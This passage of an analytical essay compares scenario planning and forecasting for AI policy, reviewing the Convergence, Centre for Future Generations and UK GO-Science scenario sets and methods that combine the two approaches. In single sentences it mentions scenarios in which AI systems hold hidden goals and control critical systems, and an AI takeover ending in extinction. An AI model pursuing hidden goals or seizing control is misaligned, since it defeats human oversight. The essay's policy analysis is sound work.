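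In October 2024, Convergence held the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston with Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Twenty-five economists, AI policy experts and forecasters considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. They imagined life in each, modeled cause and effect in the economy, and made forecasts. The conference combined scenario planning and forecasting as Katzke had proposed, but participants studied economic effects and did not test policies. A 200-page report followed in February 2025.

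*Pathways to Short AI Timelines*, published the same month, describes seven ways TAI could arrive by 2035 through two mechanisms, more computing power and AI that improves AI. Convergence concludes that people should prepare for short timelines. The number of paths is weak support for this conclusion, because seven paths with a 3% chance each would give a combined chance of at most 21%, and one obstacle, such as a chip shortage, could block several at once. But a 21% chance may be enough to justify preparing.

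By then Convergence Analysis was short of money. It had spent about $950,000 in 2024 and expected its funds to run out in June 2025. It appealed for $440,000 to last until the end of the year and another $440,000 for a reserve. Its largest project had become the AGI Social Contract, a collection of expert essays and junior research on economic policy after AGI. The main initiatives it announced for 2025 did not include comparing strategies across scenarios, and the April 2024 promise was still unfulfilled at the time of the appeal. It is unclear how the appeal ended or whether the AI Clarity programme continued in any form.

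The programme reached other organisations through the AI Scenarios Network, which Convergence founded in July 2024 and which grew to more than 30 researchers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that took part, describes it as an informal study group whose members met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios.

### From 512 combinations to five stories

The think tank began work on its own scenarios in August 2024 and published them in July 2025. It started with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI. It set aside those that mainly drive other parameters, such as a global economic crisis, and those that mainly result from other parameters, such as job losses. The researchers turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions,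 including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The researchers looked for pairs and triplets of answers they could exclude, and they describe four. Removing every combination that contains one of these would leave 210. They reduced the rest to about ten by grouping similar futures and judging which ones policymakers most needed to see, so the narrowing relied much more on judgement than on logic.

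The four exclusions are debatable too. One rules out an arms race between the US and China unless AI can already automate AI research, but governments might start racing because they expect AI to gain that ability. Another applies when there is no international agreement, and rules out a single developer being at least a year ahead of everyone else while the US leads China by less than a year. That combination is impossible if the leading developer is American, but not if it is Chinese.

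The most consequential exclusion was of futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without large-scale misuse. The researchers left out this combination "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more relevant to policy and they wanted fewer scenarios. This is reasonable if the aim is to prepare for misuse. But an official who uses the set to test a ban on open-weight models will find that such models cause serious harm in every scenario where they are powerful, so the ban will look better than it should.

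Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. In Plateau, progress slows in 2026 and a leading company bets on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and people adapt comfortably to useful but limited tools. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar open-weight model, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack businesses and local governments. Whether a policy on open models looks generous or reckless could therefore depend on which ending occurs.

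Feedback from twenty outside experts changed the scenarios. The first draft of Arms Race ended in open conflict, and the reviewers suggested a second ending, long-term rivalry between several powers. The think tank decided not to assign likelihoods, yet one of its main conclusions is that futures without disruption are unlikely. That may well be true, but scenarios chosen partly to provoke thought can't establish it. The think tank leaves readers to test particular policies.

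### The UK government's two sets

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the UK government, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November, with help from more than 70 experts. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context. Taking two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. Checking that the extremes were consistent with each other cut these to 13, and experts then voted for five that were diverse and interesting.

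The team left new UK policies out of the stories so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also deliberately avoided favourable futures. It concluded from the five scenarios that officials would be unlikely to regret reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use AI, or building international cooperation. The scenarios can't really test the value of cooperation, because none scores above 3 out of 5 for cooperation, so there is no cooperative future to compare with the others.

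The stories include turning points for 2025, so they can be roughly checked against events. In one scenario, a conflict cuts off the supply of advanced chips and pushes open-source developers towards cheaper methods. Computing power in fact kept growing quickly, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. In another, data-centre shortages push companies towards specialised AI, but general-purpose systems in fact advanced rapidly. In a third, competitively priced AI from authoritarian states spreads around the world, and China did become the leader in open-weight models. GO-Science did not publish the scenarios until April 2025, when some of these outcomes were already known.

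The scenarios were not predictions, so it matters more whether their range covered what happened. The range extended high enough, since two of the five scenarios had highly capable autonomous systems by 2030. The lowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", had the leading labs only just moving beyond advanced generative AI in 2030. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. That progress made "AI Disappoints" obsolete about four years early. The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

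Reducing each uncertainty to two extremes also left out the outcomes in between. In the high-capability scenarios, open models were either ahead of the big labs or far behind them. In reality, they were about three months behind by 2026. That lag is short enough to make misuse a concern, but long enough to matter in a race.

GO-Science rebuilt the set of scenarios in June 2026. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and rewrote all the stories.

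| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Even slow progress leaves AI writing nearly all code |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Progress slows, and open models bring more benefits |
| Augmented Growth | None | Safer AI, an economic boom, and people still involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
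| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |

The Augmented Growth scenario fills the gap left by an earlier decision to exclude favourable futures. Slow Burn comes with an outlook to 2040 in which a long slowdown leaves institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, a case missing from Convergence's grid. Take-Off is the scenario closest to existential risk, in which AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems.

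GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. But it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier, a scenario in which many companies and countries compete, is one of the less likely futures.

### Have the scenarios changed any decisions?

GO-Science reports that departments across the UK government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is good evidence that officials find them useful, but GO-Science doesn't identify a policy that officials changed, dropped or adopted as a result. Governments often keep such exercises internal, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that nothing changed. The 2026 scenarios are too recent to have much of a track record. The Centre for Future Generations describes how it built its scenarios but gives no example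 of a policymaker acting on them.

The specific policy effects that Convergence Analysis reports came from its governance programme, which is separate from its scenario work. Convergence says the programme's report on national registries for AI models informed a proposed US rule on reporting requirements, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes language from its recommendations. That report was conventional policy research on a single proposal. As results of the scenario work, Convergence lists the network, the conference, and favourable feedback from other researchers.

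## What do advocates of forecasting object, and can the two methods be combined?

Most objections to scenario planning predate Katzke's post and concern the method in general. The direct replies to Katzke are comments under the post. In the one most relevant to forecasting, the commenter defends scenarios against one of Katzke's own doubts.

### Forecasts that cover many futures

Katzke recommends scenario planning to prepare for several futures "rather than banking on a single predicted future". A forecaster can reply that only a point forecast relies on a single future. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, assume that any forecast can be written as a probability distribution and treat a single number as a summary of one. On this view, anyone who gives a probabilistic forecast is already considering many futures. They wrote soon after the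 2008 financial crisis, so they were not answering Katzke. Their point weakens Katzke's contrast between the two methods, but it doesn't reduce doubts about whether the probabilities are reliable.

The scenario planners Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) complain in turn, in *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, that forecasters run one model with high, medium and low inputs and call the results scenarios. To them, a scenario changes the context around the model. A government with a distribution of dates for TAI, for instance, still wouldn't know whether one company or twenty will have it, or whether anyone will be able to control it.

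A forecaster could account for such differences by making a separate forecast for each hypothesis. A commenter on Katzke's post, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal opinion, suggested something similar. Katzke had doubted that the four scenarios of Kilian and colleagues could predict any better than the experts surveyed for them. The commenter thought such clusters could do better than the raw forecasts, because experts may disagree about the facts but agree about what would follow from them. For example, they might agree that AGI within five to ten years is plausible if current trends hold and no new paradigm is needed, and that otherwise it could arrive at any time from about 2040 to 2100. They can later estimate how likely each case is.

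This example also shows how a median forecast can mislead planners. Someone who gave the two cases equal weight in 2024 would have had a median date for AGI between 2034 and 2040, but neither case has AGI arriving in those years.

Katzke agreed in principle but doubted that experts agree about enough of these relationships. The study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters, which form 91 pairs. Question wording might also distort experts' answers about relationships, as it does their answers about dates. Katzke wanted data on whether people agree more in their conditional forecasts (forecasts of one event that assume another happens) than in their ordinary ones.

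The figure of 91 may be too high, because many pairs hardly affect each other, or too low, because some effects depend on three parameters at once and 14 parameters make 364 triplets. The commenter's defence doesn't fit this study well, because the survey included no questions about what would follow from what. The clusters therefore can't reflect the agreement the commenter had in mind.

### Deciding which scenario is likelier

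*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), published more than three years before Katzke's post, discusses four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, in which the country is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, ask how a set that includes "rise, fall, and everything in between" can help anyone choose a policy. They argue that decision-makers need to know which future is most likely.

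Katzke concedes the point, so the main dispute is with scenario planners who reject probabilities on principle. Ramirez and colleagues hold that probabilities are "impossible to use in radically uncertain contexts", and that pretending otherwise can do harm. They think a scenario set in 2040 is useful because it changes how people think in the coming weeks or months, even if 2040 turns out differently. The UK government's scenario team also declined to estimate likelihoods.

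Some ways of choosing a strategy work without probabilities. In the earlier example with three strategies, a planner could simply pick the one with the best worst case. But that rule is very sensitive to which scenarios are included. Adding one remote disaster in which a strategy fails completely could rule that strategy out. Planners can prevent this by leaving out far-fetched scenarios, but that requires a rough judgement of probability. Peter Schwartz, who helped to spread scenario planning in business, advises planners to choose scenarios that are about equally likely.

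I think the better argument for Ramirez's side is about what numbers do to a discussion.

Goodwin and Wright observe that when people disagree about a probability, analysts often average the answers without examining the reasons behind them. A scenario lays out those reasons so that others can dispute them.

### Stories that seem too likely

A war with China that begins with a clash in the Taiwan Strait can't be more likely than a war with China from any cause. Scoblic and Tetlock warn that people might judge it more likely anyway, because a specific story is easier to believe. Every added event lowers the story's probability. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance (0.9^10).

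Using several scenarios doesn't solve the problem. In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes experiments in which experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada. After working through detailed scenarios, they gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than one, which cannot be correct. They found each scenario more believable without finding the others less so. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research.

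This is awkward for planners who refuse to use probabilities, because they are presumably just as prone to the error but have no total to check. Someone who finds that their four probabilities add up to 140% at least knows that something is wrong.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast in the form of a single detailed scenario. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. In one ending, a race with China leads to human extinction, and in the other, developers slow down and keep control. At the time, the writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, although their median dates were later.

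Events are extremely unlikely to follow the whole story, as with any story this detailed. Its central idea, that automated research would greatly speed up AI progress, could still be right even if most of the details are wrong. A reader who finds the story convincing may become too confident about the date, but a scenario with dates also lets people check it against what happens.

### Learning from mistakes

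Forecasters find out when they are wrong, but scenario planners say they aren't predicting anything, so events can't correct them in the same way. Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasters also complain about the lack of consistent evidence that scenario planning has the benefits its supporters claim. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of whether companies that used scenario planning performed better, and they considered its replies from 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies too few for even tentative conclusions.

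Goodwin and Wright also describe a scenario exercise with the directors of a European bank's mortgage business, a few months before the American sub-prime crisis. The directors identified nothing that could lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering increasing its own sub-prime lending. Goodwin and Wright suggest inviting outsiders with contrary views to such exercises, but they don't know whether outsiders would have helped here.

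Goodwin and Wright are just as critical of forecasting. For rare events, statistical methods have too few past cases to use, and experts get too little feedback to improve. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, can't cover an event until someone thinks of it. Goodwin and Wright recommend strategies that are flexible, diversified or insurable, along with procedures that make people argue against their group's plan. Insurance is no use against extinction, but the advice to be flexible is much like Convergence's advice to start with cooperation and stay ready to switch.

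The National Academy of Public Administration's *Standing Panel News* partially defends scenario planning on the grounds that its benefits, such as noticing change sooner, are indirect and hard to measure. Even at the oil company Shell, which pioneered the method in business, its advocates sometimes struggled to explain its value to senior managers. The difficulty of measuring the benefits may explain why the evidence is thin, but it doesn't show that the method works. Thin evidence is a weaker objection when the subject is existential risk, because nobody can usefully score a forecast of extinction either.

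In one large experiment on a related question, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014) randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Participants worked alone, worked alone but saw other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid errors such as probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, extend trends, and guard against overconfidence.

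Over the 85 questions scored in the first year, probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did (p = .026), and scenario training was better than no training. The table gives Brier scores for questions open for at least a month, as simple averages across the three ways of working. Mellers and colleagues use the scale from 0 to 2, on which someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

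| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In these averages, nearly all the benefit of scenario training comes in the first week. Imagining more futures may help most when people know little about a question, though Mellers and colleagues did not test that explanation. They dropped scenario training in the second year and kept the more effective course.

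The experiment is evidence against scenario training as a way to make short-term forecasts, but much weaker evidence against scenario planning as Katzke proposes it. Participants predicted events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, and the questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Participants didn't have to choose a strategy for the next twenty years, so the experiment couldn't measure whether scenarios improve such choices.

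### Clusters of questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose to combine the methods by linking each long-term scenario to a cluster of short-term questions. Planners write the scenarios, then look for events in the next few years that would suggest the world is heading towards each one. They turn these into questions so precise that a clairvoyant could answer without asking what they meant. Forecasters then estimate the probabilities, and planners revise the scenarios as the forecasts change and the answers become known.

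For the "Triumphant China" scenario, the questions include whether China will control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020 and whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023. A single answer would settle little, but if all the forecasts in a cluster moved the same way, the United States might want to adjust its strategy, and it could do so before any of the events happened. The questions look only a short way ahead because Scoblic and Tetlock accept that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away.

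A forecast can help a planner estimate how likely a scenario is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a planner thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing some test next year if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. Good forecasters put the overall chance at 50%. If *p* is the probability of the fast scenario, then 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so *p* is 75%. But if the planner should have put the chance in the slow scenario at 40%, the same forecast implies that *p* is only 50%.

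The forecasters will build a track record on questions like this one, but the planner's 60% and 20% are much harder to check, because at most one of the two scenarios will happen. If the test result is equally likely in both scenarios, the forecast gives no information about which one is coming. One example is Anthropic's worry that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, tried a similar idea at about the same time. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) used crowd forecasts of trends such as US–China relations and remote work to inform scenarios for 2025.

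By August 2026, RAND and Metaculus had published a fuller procedure, which they call integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the time frame and who will use the results.
2. Write scenarios, break them down into driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into precise questions. Keep the questions whose answers would be most useful for a decision.
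3. Arrange the questions on a map that links them to their signals and driving forces.
4. Feed the forecasts and the reasons for them back into the scenarios, and reconsider the assumptions when an answer is surprising.
5. Brief policymakers in time for their planning cycle, then repeat.

The second step finds the right questions to forecast, which Katzke hoped scenario planning would do. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) similarly supports combining the two methods. It recommends that intelligence analysts use forecasting to supplement scenario planning and other established methods, not replace them.

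### Underwriters and catastrophe stories

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a different combination that focuses more on disasters. They think the main difficulty with advanced AI is that nobody has yet thought of many of the possible catastrophes, so nobody can give them a probability. In their procedure, an agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then judge how likely that catastrophe is within a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their estimates, publishes the results and writes another story.

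In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it in the New York subway. The story specifies the time of day and the number of subway cars and passengers, so that underwriters have something definite to assess. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This should help with persuasive detail, because the people who invent a story don't decide how likely it is. But the underwriters still have to read the story, and if it's vivid it could sway them too.

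The precedent for this is a US government programme on terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. But the exercise covers only losses, so it doesn't show that underwriters can do the harder task of estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

The proposal also seems less suited to existential risk than to disasters that society would survive. In its mathematical model, catastrophes can recur, and each causes a loss drawn from a distribution with a finite average. If a type of disaster happens λ times a year on average, with an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. Extinction can happen only once, and it is hard to assign it a finite loss.

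No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these combined methods improves decisions. The think tank's project used real forecasts, which shows that people can collect them for this purpose. RAND and Metaculus describe their approach as exploratory, and Carpenter and colleagues support theirs with a mathematical model.

Such methods are quickly getting cheaper to run. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on standard questions. A planning office could therefore afford to keep a large cluster of questions up to date. The first challenge Alexander lists is whether AI can also make good conditional forecasts. Question clusters depend on these, because someone has to judge how likely each signal would be in each scenario.
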